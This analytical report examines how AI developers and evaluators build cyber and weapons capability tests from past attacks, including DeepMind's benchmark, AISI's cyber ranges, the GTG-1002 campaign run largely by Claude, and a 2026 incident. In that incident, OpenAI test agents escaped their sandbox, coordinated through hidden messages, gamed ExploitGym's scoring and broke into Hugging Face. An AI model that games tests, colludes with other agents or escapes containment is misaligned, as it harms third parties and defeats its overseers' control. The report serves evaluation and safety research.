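The criticism applies to all three companies on explosives, because their categories don't include conventional bombs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths in a single incident as severe harm, and a large bomb can kill that many. But companies also have rules outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework leaves less catastrophic harms to its Usage Policy, so a model may refuse to explain how to make a bomb even though the framework doesn't require testing whether it can.

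The complaint that company thresholds centre on lone attackers is only partly right. Anthropic's CB-1 covers groups as well as individuals, its CB-2 describes a well-funded team, and OpenAI's Critical level describes an expert. None of the current chemical and biological definitions names a state as the attacker. However, one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, an exercise with experts, may have dealt with a state's needs. It tested for the level of safeguards above the one then in use, which Anthropic's policy at the time tied to a threshold for state programmes.

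OpenAI provides the best evidence for the point about classified intelligence. Its first framework, published in 2023, tracked nuclear and radiological threats alongside the others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the revised version names biological and chemical threats. OpenAI now says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside of a classified context". It also points to physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. These are a good reason to rank nuclear weapons lower, but they do not make chemical weapons any harder to test for.

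### Whether the worst outcome should come first

Defenders of the companies' priorities can reply that the first safeguards should target the worst outcome, and the death tolls support them. Righetti's central figure for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, about as many as 180,000 attacks like the one on the Tokyo subway would cause. Even if a chemical attack were a thousand times as likely, the epidemic would still account for nearly all of the expected deaths. The epidemic figure is very uncertain, but it would have to be too high by a huge factor to reverse the order.

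That is a good argument about where the first safeguard should go, but it is much less useful for choosing later tests. A company that already has ten biological tests will probably learn more from its first chemical test than from another set of virology questions, and adding chemical tests need not weaken the biological safeguards.

Ranking weapons by expected deaths also does not account for attackers switching between them. Aum turned to sarin partly because its biological weapons had failed. If safeguards make biological weapons harder to build, some attackers will try something else, and a company that has tested its model only for help with biological weapons will not know how much the model could help them.

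Aum's history supports the argument about early warning better than the argument about rehearsal. The cult worked on biological weapons before chemical ones, so it did not rehearse with the easier weapon first. But it gave plenty of warning, from a smell neighbours reported in 1993 to the sarin attack in Matsumoto the following year. An AI company that watched for requests about chemical weapons might have a similar chance to notice a group early.

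Of the three companies' thresholds, DeepMind's tracked level comes closest to what Hersman and Nelson asked for. It appeared two months after their essay and covers chemical attacks too small to count as severe. But it is still limited to attackers with low to medium resources, which leaves out most states. Outsiders don't know the reference scenarios, so they can't tell whether it would cover a group like Aum.

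## Google DeepMind's cyber benchmark built from recorded attacks

Google DeepMind has disclosed more about how it built its cyber tests than about its scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, a far larger record than bioterrorism offers. Cyber security should therefore be the field where past attacks are most likely to support a good test.

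The team first published its framework in March 2025. It thought defenders learned too little from existing tests, because a company that knows a model is good at a hacking puzzle still doesn't know which defences to buy. The researchers proposed measuring how much a model lowers the cost of an attack. Finding a *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, can take an expert months, which keeps many attackers from trying. If AI did part of that work, more attackers could try. The researchers compared their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods, with typical attacks in place of the goods.

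### Two ways of describing an attack

The researchers took their attack chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages:

1. *Reconnaissance*: gathering information about the target.
2. *Weaponisation*: preparing the malicious software or message.
3. *Delivery*: getting it to the target.
4. *Exploitation*: using a weakness to make it run.
5. *Installation*: gaining a lasting foothold.
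6. *Command and control*: directing the compromised machines from outside.
7. *Actions on objectives*: stealing or destroying data, or whatever else the attacker came to do.

For finer detail they used MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real attacks, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It separates *tactics*, which are goals such as getting into a network or taking data out, from *techniques*, which are ways of achieving them. Defenders use it to describe intrusions in standard terms and to check which techniques they could detect.

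ATT&CK is therefore a collection of precedents. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) acknowledged in a summary for general readers, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, that such frameworks were not designed for attackers who use AI. They responded by keeping the old description of an attack and asking where AI might make it faster, cheaper or easier.

### From 12,000 attempts to seven types of attack

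The record of the 12,000 attempts came from Google's threat intelligence staff, who had studied how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, Google's AI model. The groups had asked for help with tasks such as researching targets, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and finding sensitive documents in large collections. The record would leave out groups that Google had not identified and anyone who used another company's model or ran an open one privately. For a wider view, the researchers added breach data from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, and a list of significant cyber incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

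They then chose seven types of attack based on how common each type was, how much harm it could do, and how much attackers were likely to gain from AI.

| Type | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people into giving access or information | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 |
| Malware | Runs harmful software on the victim's machines | WannaCry ransomware, 2017 |
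| Denial of service | Overloads a service so that nobody can use it | Attack on the internet company Dyn, 2016 |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts or alters communications | Superfish adware, 2015 |
| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website | Heartland Payment Systems breach, 2008 |
| Zero-day attack | Uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants malicious code in web pages that others visit | Attacks on Roundcube webmail, 2024 |

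These types overlap. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was both malware and a zero-day attack. A single attack may begin with phishing and end with ransomware. The list is therefore more useful for checking that the tests cover many kinds of activity than for counting attacks.

### Finding the expensive stages

To find where AI could help attackers most, the researchers looked for *bottlenecks*, the stages of an attack that take the most effort. They combined Mandiant's accounts of real breaches with a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google. The survey covered 13 damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the breaches at Target and Equifax. Each expert estimated, for two of the attacks, what every stage would cost a moderately skilled Google security specialist without AI tools. Seven attacks got two independent estimates, and the other six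 got one estimate and comments from a second expert.

The team converted working days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and averaged 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%.

These averages depend heavily on which attacks were on the list. The final stage, actions on objectives, cost an average of $525,000 across 13 cases. The average falls to $16,500 without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage attack that reached its victims through a software supplier.

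The researchers had also picked these attacks for their exceptional impact, so we learn little from them about the stages at which ordinary attackers get stuck and give up. Brent and McKelvey faced the same difficulty when they generalised from Breivik. The experts did estimate the minimum cost of each stage for a sophisticated attacker, so that the results would not simply reproduce old mistakes. That helps correct for attackers who were wasteful, but the ones who failed are still missing from the data.

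### How Gemini 2.0 Flash did

The team took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. The challenges were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a computer system. Some involved a weakness in a single machine, some required staying hidden from security software, and others involved working through a simulated network. The model could issue at most 30 commands per challenge.

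Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model of the time, solved 11 of the 50. It managed both of the trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success also varied by skill:

| Skill | Success rate | Probable count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and blame) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
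| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper gives only the percentages. If each challenge counts towards one skill, the numbers in the last column are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 11 out of 50. These numbers are so small that one more success in reconnaissance would have doubled its rate. The groups may also have differed in difficulty as well as in subject.

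The model often got a command slightly wrong, which ruined challenges with many steps, or kept trying small variations of a standard approach. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that it did better at avoiding detection because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. They concluded that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities" and that AI at that time mainly helped them work faster and on a larger scale. This was a fair reading of the results in early 2025, but it was soon out of date.

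### Stages that other tests neglected

Using past attacks made this benchmark broader than most. Many tests of AI hacking focused on finding and exploiting software flaws, probably because they are easy to set up and mark. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these tests often overlooked *evasion* (hiding from defenders) and *persistence* (keeping access to a system).

An independent review supports them. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, sorted existing benchmarks by the same seven stages and judged coverage "very limited" for delivery, exploitation, installation, and command and control. (They counted the search for software flaws under weaponisation, where they found more tests.)

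Guo and colleagues had found examples of AI-assisted persistence only in research papers, not in real attacks. But attackers needed lasting access long before they had AI, so anyone who works through the stages of an ordinary intrusion will think to test for it. Here, using past attacks as a guide corrected a different kind of anchoring, on a convenient test format.

The claim that AI shows "significant potential" in these stages has weaker support, since it depends largely on the 40% success rate, from what were probably 15 challenges. Evasion would be worth testing even if the score were low, because an attacker caught on the first day may achieve very little, however good the break-in was.

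### Techniques with no recorded use

The benchmark also weights individual techniques by how often attackers use them in practice. This is sensible for helping defenders with the attacks they will probably face soon, but riskier for noticing a new danger early.

Suppose a tester has records of 100 attacks. Attackers used technique A in 70 of them and technique B in 30. Technique C is possible in principle, but nobody has ever seen it. The tester gives each technique a weight equal to its share of the records and compares two models:

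| Technique | Recorded uses | Weight | Older model succeeds | Newer model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.7 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30 | 0.3 | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

The older model scores 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% + 0 × 0% = 17%. The newer model also scores 17%, because its 90% success at technique C is multiplied by zero. If it had instead improved by only ten percentage points at technique A, it would have scored 24%.

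This example illustrates weighting by prevalence in general, not the formula that Rodriguez and colleagues used. They report success rates and a chart of likely cost savings rather than one weighted score.

A common statistical fix is to add one imaginary use to each technique, so that none has a weight of zero. Technique C would then have a weight of 1/103, and the newer model's score would rise by less than one percentage point. To make the change visible, the tester would have to give C a larger weight based on something outside the records, such as the harm it could cause.

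Price indexes have a similar problem with new products, which have no weight until statisticians add them to the basket. In cyber security the problem extends to known techniques that attackers seldom use. Attackers may avoid a technique because it costs too much, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. A technique may therefore get a low weight just before its use grows. They partly avoided this by considering severity and the likely benefit from AI when they chose the seven types. That is presumably why they included zero-day attacks, which usually require advanced attackers.

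Defenders of precedent can point out that AI has so far mostly sped up familiar kinds of attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) took this view in April. It cited a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla then fixed in a single release. Earlier AI-assisted efforts had found about a tenth as many, but none of the 271 belonged to a new class. If this pattern holds, a catalogue like ATT&CK will remain a good list of what to test. The weights would still need to change quickly, because a tenfold increase in one activity can make last year's frequencies misleading.

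### Keeping the basket up to date

Rodriguez and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that the basket should reflect "current and anticipated methodologies" and promised to update it continuously as models and real misuse changed. But security specialists knew all seven attack types long before capable language models existed, so the benchmark anticipates future attacks mostly through its choice of stages to test.

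By November 2025 the company had revised the benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 by shortcuts the designers had not intended. Experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them.

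The 11 hard challenges solved are not directly comparable with the one solved in March, because the new model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, could search the web, and needed to succeed only once. A model with a 2% chance on each try would have about a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries. But the comparison with Gemini 2.5 comes from the same report and suggests the old set was close to its limit.

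Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, so the company decided that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold. The new challenges also improve on the first set's coverage by including all seven types of attack from the March paper, but the types themselves did not change.

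Irregular, a security testing company, built *CyScenarioBench*, another benchmark based on realistic attack scenarios. Irregular observes that models often do well on single tasks but fail to combine them, and concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. Gemini 3 Pro's gap between 11 of 12 and 0 of 13 fits that observation, but the observation supports the opposite conclusion, because a test that misses this kind of failure makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

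Updates based on real misuse always come after the misuse, since somebody first has to notice, investigate and classify the attack. The examples that Rodriguez and colleagues published from the 12,000 attempts were requests for help with particular tasks, but later in 2025 attackers had an AI model carry out most of an espionage campaign. The paper did list autonomous cyber agents among the risks, but the records contained little from which to build a test for them.

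### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out a long attack by themselves. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for all of them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

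The figures had risen by May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for exact comparisons. The 95% interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six. The first success on Cooling Tower means more than the difference between three and six.

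These results made some recent conclusions outdated. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models available up to the end of January 2026 and found that they consistently failed challenges that needed long-range planning. Less than three months later, a model had completed all 32 steps.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold in the 14 months between the DeepMind framework and AISI's May results, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of the trend. It would be hard to keep a benchmark current by revising it once a year, even if attackers invented no new techniques.

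### Which real attacks the range resembles

Experts built the network in "The Last Ones" and arranged its weaknesses in a sequence, rather than re-creating a particular historical attack. Digital Watch describes the result as modelled on the attack chain for large organisations. It most closely resembles real intrusions in which someone who already has a foothold in a company's network works towards control of all of it, as ransomware gangs and data thieves have done many times.

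The resemblance is strongest for victims with weak security. According to AISI, the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. The ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access, so a model doesn't have to deceive an employee or find its own way in. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business networks once it had access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

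A noisy attacker can therefore do as well on the range as a quiet one. This means the range doesn't test evasion, which Rodriguez and colleagues had said other tests neglected. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash did comparatively well at that skill. The range is also a poor model of long espionage operations such as SolarWinds, where the attackers had to stay unnoticed for months. It is hard to guess whether defenders would make much difference. They might stop a model that now succeeds only because nobody is watching, or the model might adapt once it had a reason to be careful.

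RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, as do Liu and colleagues. AISI plans to build ranges with live monitoring and incident response. Tests on these ranges would be more like an attack on a bank or a ministry.

A range with a planned sequence of steps can still reveal abilities that its designers did not plan for, if someone examines what the model did as well as how far it got. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which presented an open set of ranges, found that AI systems identified vulnerabilities outside the benchmark's own set and altered their attack code to get past a machine's defences. Experts discovered Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts in a similar way, by reading the transcripts. A count of completed steps would miss such behaviour. It would also miss a model that left the range and attacked somebody else's systems,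 as AI agents under test did in 2026.

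## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by an AI model

In mid-September 2025, six months after Google DeepMind published its benchmark, Anthropic found hackers using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It disclosed the campaign in November and named the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for groups that misuse AI). Earlier hackers had mostly asked AI for help with particular tasks, but this group had Claude do most of the hacking while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

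### Who did what

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

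The attackers built software that divided an operation into tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Once they had got past Claude's safeguards, the model mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords. It also sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use the stolen passwords, and what data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign.

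Two examples in the full report show how little human time this took. Finding and exploiting a weakness took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. Extracting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's. At the midpoints of those ranges, people supplied about 4% of the working time in the first example and 5% in the second.

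Claude also made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and described publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Familiar methods, fewer people

Most of the campaign would have looked familiar to a specialist in state espionage. A government-backed group targeted companies and ministries to steal information, relying more on open-source network scanners and password crackers than on its own malware. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the attackers had used no fundamentally new techniques. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

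The operation was new in how few people it needed. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) An ordinary scanning program is also faster than a person, but Claude could read the results and work out what to try next.

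A threat modeller who started from earlier Chinese espionage would therefore have got the attacker, the aim and most of the attack path right, but would probably have expected a team of skilled people to carry out the attack. The modeller would not have learned otherwise from records of AI misuse. Royal Hansen of Google told the same hearing that, until recently, government-backed hackers had used generative AI mainly for common tasks such as troubleshooting and research.

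The trend in misuse gave a better warning than any single case. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the trend in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March 2025 attackers were copying and pasting text from chatbots. After Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming tool, they used it to write scripts faster. In a June case that Anthropic called "vibe hacking", people still directed the operation closely. Someone who extended this trend might have expected something like GTG-1002, while a test modelled on the latest known case would have underestimated the next one.

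### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic's public report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to look for the same attackers in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it offered nothing to act on and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing defences could detect. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information. Such disclosures have strengthened Anthropic's reputation for openness, according to Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic*.

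Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. That helps those organisations defend themselves, but everyone else still has to take the account largely on trust.

The case for blaming China has the same weakness. Graham cited the network the attackers used to hide themselves, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched China's, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Another group could imitate the hours. The technical evidence would be more convincing, but Anthropic has not published it in enough detail for outsiders to check.

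Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that they used Claude because American models were the best available. In September 2026, Anthropic described the campaign as the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group, which is more cautious than its original wording.

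### How autonomous the campaign was

Klein agreed with the sceptics that the operation was not fully automatic. He told CyberScoop that people built the framework, which was the hardest part. The estimate of 80 to 90% covers tactical work, so it seems to leave out most of the effort of building the framework. Anthropic based the estimate on the volume and timing of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation.

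Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cyber security professor, called the campaign "a hybrid model" and thought existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the label "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the published facts better than Anthropic's "without substantial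 human intervention".

People can do a small share of the work and still be essential to it. Suppose an operation has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Working alone, it completes all 20 about 1% of the time. If a person checks the work after every four steps and can order up to five attempts at each block, the chance of success rises to about 69%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the person always spots a failure, that attempts are independent and that failures don't alert the defenders. But the example shows how short reviews, combined with the option to retry, could greatly improve an operation's chance of success.

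### What earlier tests had shown

Developers had published tests of both single skills and longer operations. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) described models as "advancing toward human-level cyber offense capabilities in some scenarios". Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives results for 48 challenges in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and network attacks. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that the success rate on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, had roughly doubled between two Claude models released about seven months apart.

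| Test | Mainly measures | Model and release date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, ten attempts per challenge | Single skills | Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | 35.9% |
| Irregular's challenges | Single skills | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 31 of 48 |
| Cybench, ten attempts per challenge | Single skills | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 76.5% |
| One cyber range, ordinary tools only | A whole operation | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 2 of 5 trials |

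The tests of whole operations were more reassuring. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested Sonnet 4.5 on cyber ranges where it had to enter a network, find its way around and take data out. Anthropic concluded that there was still "a critical gap" in the model's ability to run mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. CyberScoop reported this when the model came out, about two weeks after Anthropic had detected GTG-1002, whose operators had presumably been using older models.

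Anthropic's conclusion is consistent with the campaign if "mostly autonomous" means working without a person to approve each stage. But a reader wondering whether spies could already use Claude for most of an intrusion would probably have wrongly concluded that they couldn't.

In a later account of the range tests, Anthropic wrote that the model could make no meaningful progress on five of nine ranges without a specialised toolkit. For the Claude 4 models, that toolkit was Incalmo, developed at Carnegie Mellon. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* describes it as a small library of high-level actions inspired by MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour that DeepMind also used. GTG-1002 built its own framework. A developer that wants to know what a well-funded group could do should therefore give more weight to results with good tools than to results without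 them.

An attacker with many targets also doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a group that tried 30 organisations would break into three on average, and would have about a 96% chance of breaking into at least one. Two successes in five trials is therefore worrying for defenders, even though Anthropic listed it as a caveat because the model did not succeed consistently.

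In this case, tests of single skills gave the better warning, because the attackers' framework and their reviews made up for the model's difficulty in combining skills. But nobody knew what score on a set of puzzles would be enough for a real campaign. The rising scores were a sign that some kind of attack was coming, but nobody could tell from them when it would happen or what it would look like.

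The most direct warning came from researchers at New York University. According to CyberScoop, they had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 that used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. They combined existing capabilities and tested the result instead of waiting for criminals to do so, which is close to capability-first testing.

### What developers changed

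The clearest documented changes are Anthropic's own, mostly to detection. The company improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, began work on early detection of autonomous attacks, and said it had built the "attack pattern" into its security controls and cyber harm policies. So the campaign changed Anthropic's threat model, at least for monitoring.

Anthropic's published tests changed less at first. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released after the disclosure, still grouped most of its cyber tests by skill, much as the Claude 4 card had in May 2025. The Mythos 5 card included two benchmarks on finding new vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic, but one of them, CyberGym, had already appeared in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published before the disclosure. The company said it adds benchmarks as new ones appear and models improve. GTG-1002 showed a different danger, that of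 a model carrying out a familiar operation with public tools.

Changes at other companies are harder to trace to the campaign. Graham testified that Anthropic had shared indicators with other leading AI developers, which would help them look for similar misuse but doesn't show that they changed their tests. Google DeepMind reported its 13 start-to-finish challenges in the same month as Anthropic's disclosure, so it is very unlikely to have designed them in response. The UK's AISI says it moved from puzzles to multi-step attacks to keep pace with better models. Much of the shift towards testing whole operations therefore probably happened because models were solving the older puzzles.

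### The campaign as a new precedent

Within months, other writers were using GTG-1002 as a reference case. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls, calls it "a qualitative change". *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) claims that the campaign "settled a question" and that the language model is now the attacker, under supervision. *FragBench* (2026), which presents a cyber benchmark, lists the campaign first in its table of reported incidents and repeats the 80 to 90% figure. That figure is one company's estimate, and a benchmark that treated it as a measurement would overstate the evidence for it.

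Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that the method the company documented in 2025 has spread to "every class of actors we investigated". These included a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

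These cases strengthen Anthropic's 2025 claim that less experienced groups could potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. The claim had weak support then because the evidence came from a well-resourced group that had built a framework that was difficult to make. By 2026 anyone could download similar software, and Anthropic had found a political activist and individual criminals each running campaigns against several victims. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They also don't show that the later attackers copied GTG-1002, since better models and public tools could have led them to the same methods independently.

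A test modelled on GTG-1002 would involve a state-backed team with its own framework and a person approving each main stage. It would measure how far AI lets a few operators do the work of many, which most hacking puzzles cannot measure. But by September 2026 its choice of attacker would have been too narrow, because it left out the activist and the lone criminals.

Like Google's records of misuse, the precedent is also biased towards attackers whom an AI company can see. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect the group only because the group had used Anthropic's systems. Future attackers may have less need of closed models such as Anthropic's, since *Sovereign by necessity* describes the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks as "real but narrowing". Finally, a test based on the campaign would assume that a person chooses the targets, but no person chose them in the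 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test.

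## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. (An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and work through a long task by itself.) No person chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas people did choose the targets of GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

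### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software to capture a hidden flag, as in the exercises that Google DeepMind used. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. AI companies commonly promise to test this way so that they don't underestimate a model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

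OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, those agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the 1,200 had joined the attack.

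The break-in began after one agent found and shared working Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online. By 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it who was responsible.

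### Cheating on a test that nobody could pass

METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But because of the published ExploitGym paper, they expected a further check on whether they had used the intended weakness. They aimed to learn how this check worked from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate.

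OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) focuses more on agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes some that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so these agents could have passed by submitting their flags and gained nothing by continuing the attack.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 tasks, 22% of the 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

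The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined it with two co-authors. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, they found that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Knox thinks this lack of an extra penalty for cheating was probably one reason for the behaviour.

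METR's account of the motive is the best available, but it has limits. The researchers relied heavily on AI systems, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove confidential information, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

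### An attacker without a human motive

Cyber threat models of the time mostly described states, criminals and unskilled users. The agents had different motives from all of these, and different measures might have stopped them.

| Attacker | Usual aim | What an AI developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| State group | Intelligence or disruption | Detect the misuse and close the accounts |
| Criminal gang | Money | Detect the misuse and close the accounts |
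| Unskilled user | Varies | Make the model refuse dangerous requests |
| Agent under test | Passing the test | Contain the agent, monitor it and stop the run |

Checking customers' identities would not have helped, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Refusals would not have helped either, because OpenAI had asked for hacking and only the target was wrong. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do. A motive like that gives little warning, because the attack involved no grudge or buyer for stolen data that investigators could have looked for.

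No human intended the attack, but METR found that the agents' written reasoning often described it as outside their task and unethical. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

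The developer running a test also decides how many potential attackers there are, whereas an analyst studying human attackers has to estimate how many people have the ability and what share of them want to use it. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board, a developer that launched 20,000 agents would have about an 86% chance of getting at least one board. A test on a hundred agents would probably miss the behaviour. Once a board exists, other agents can find it and join, so the agents no longer behave independently.

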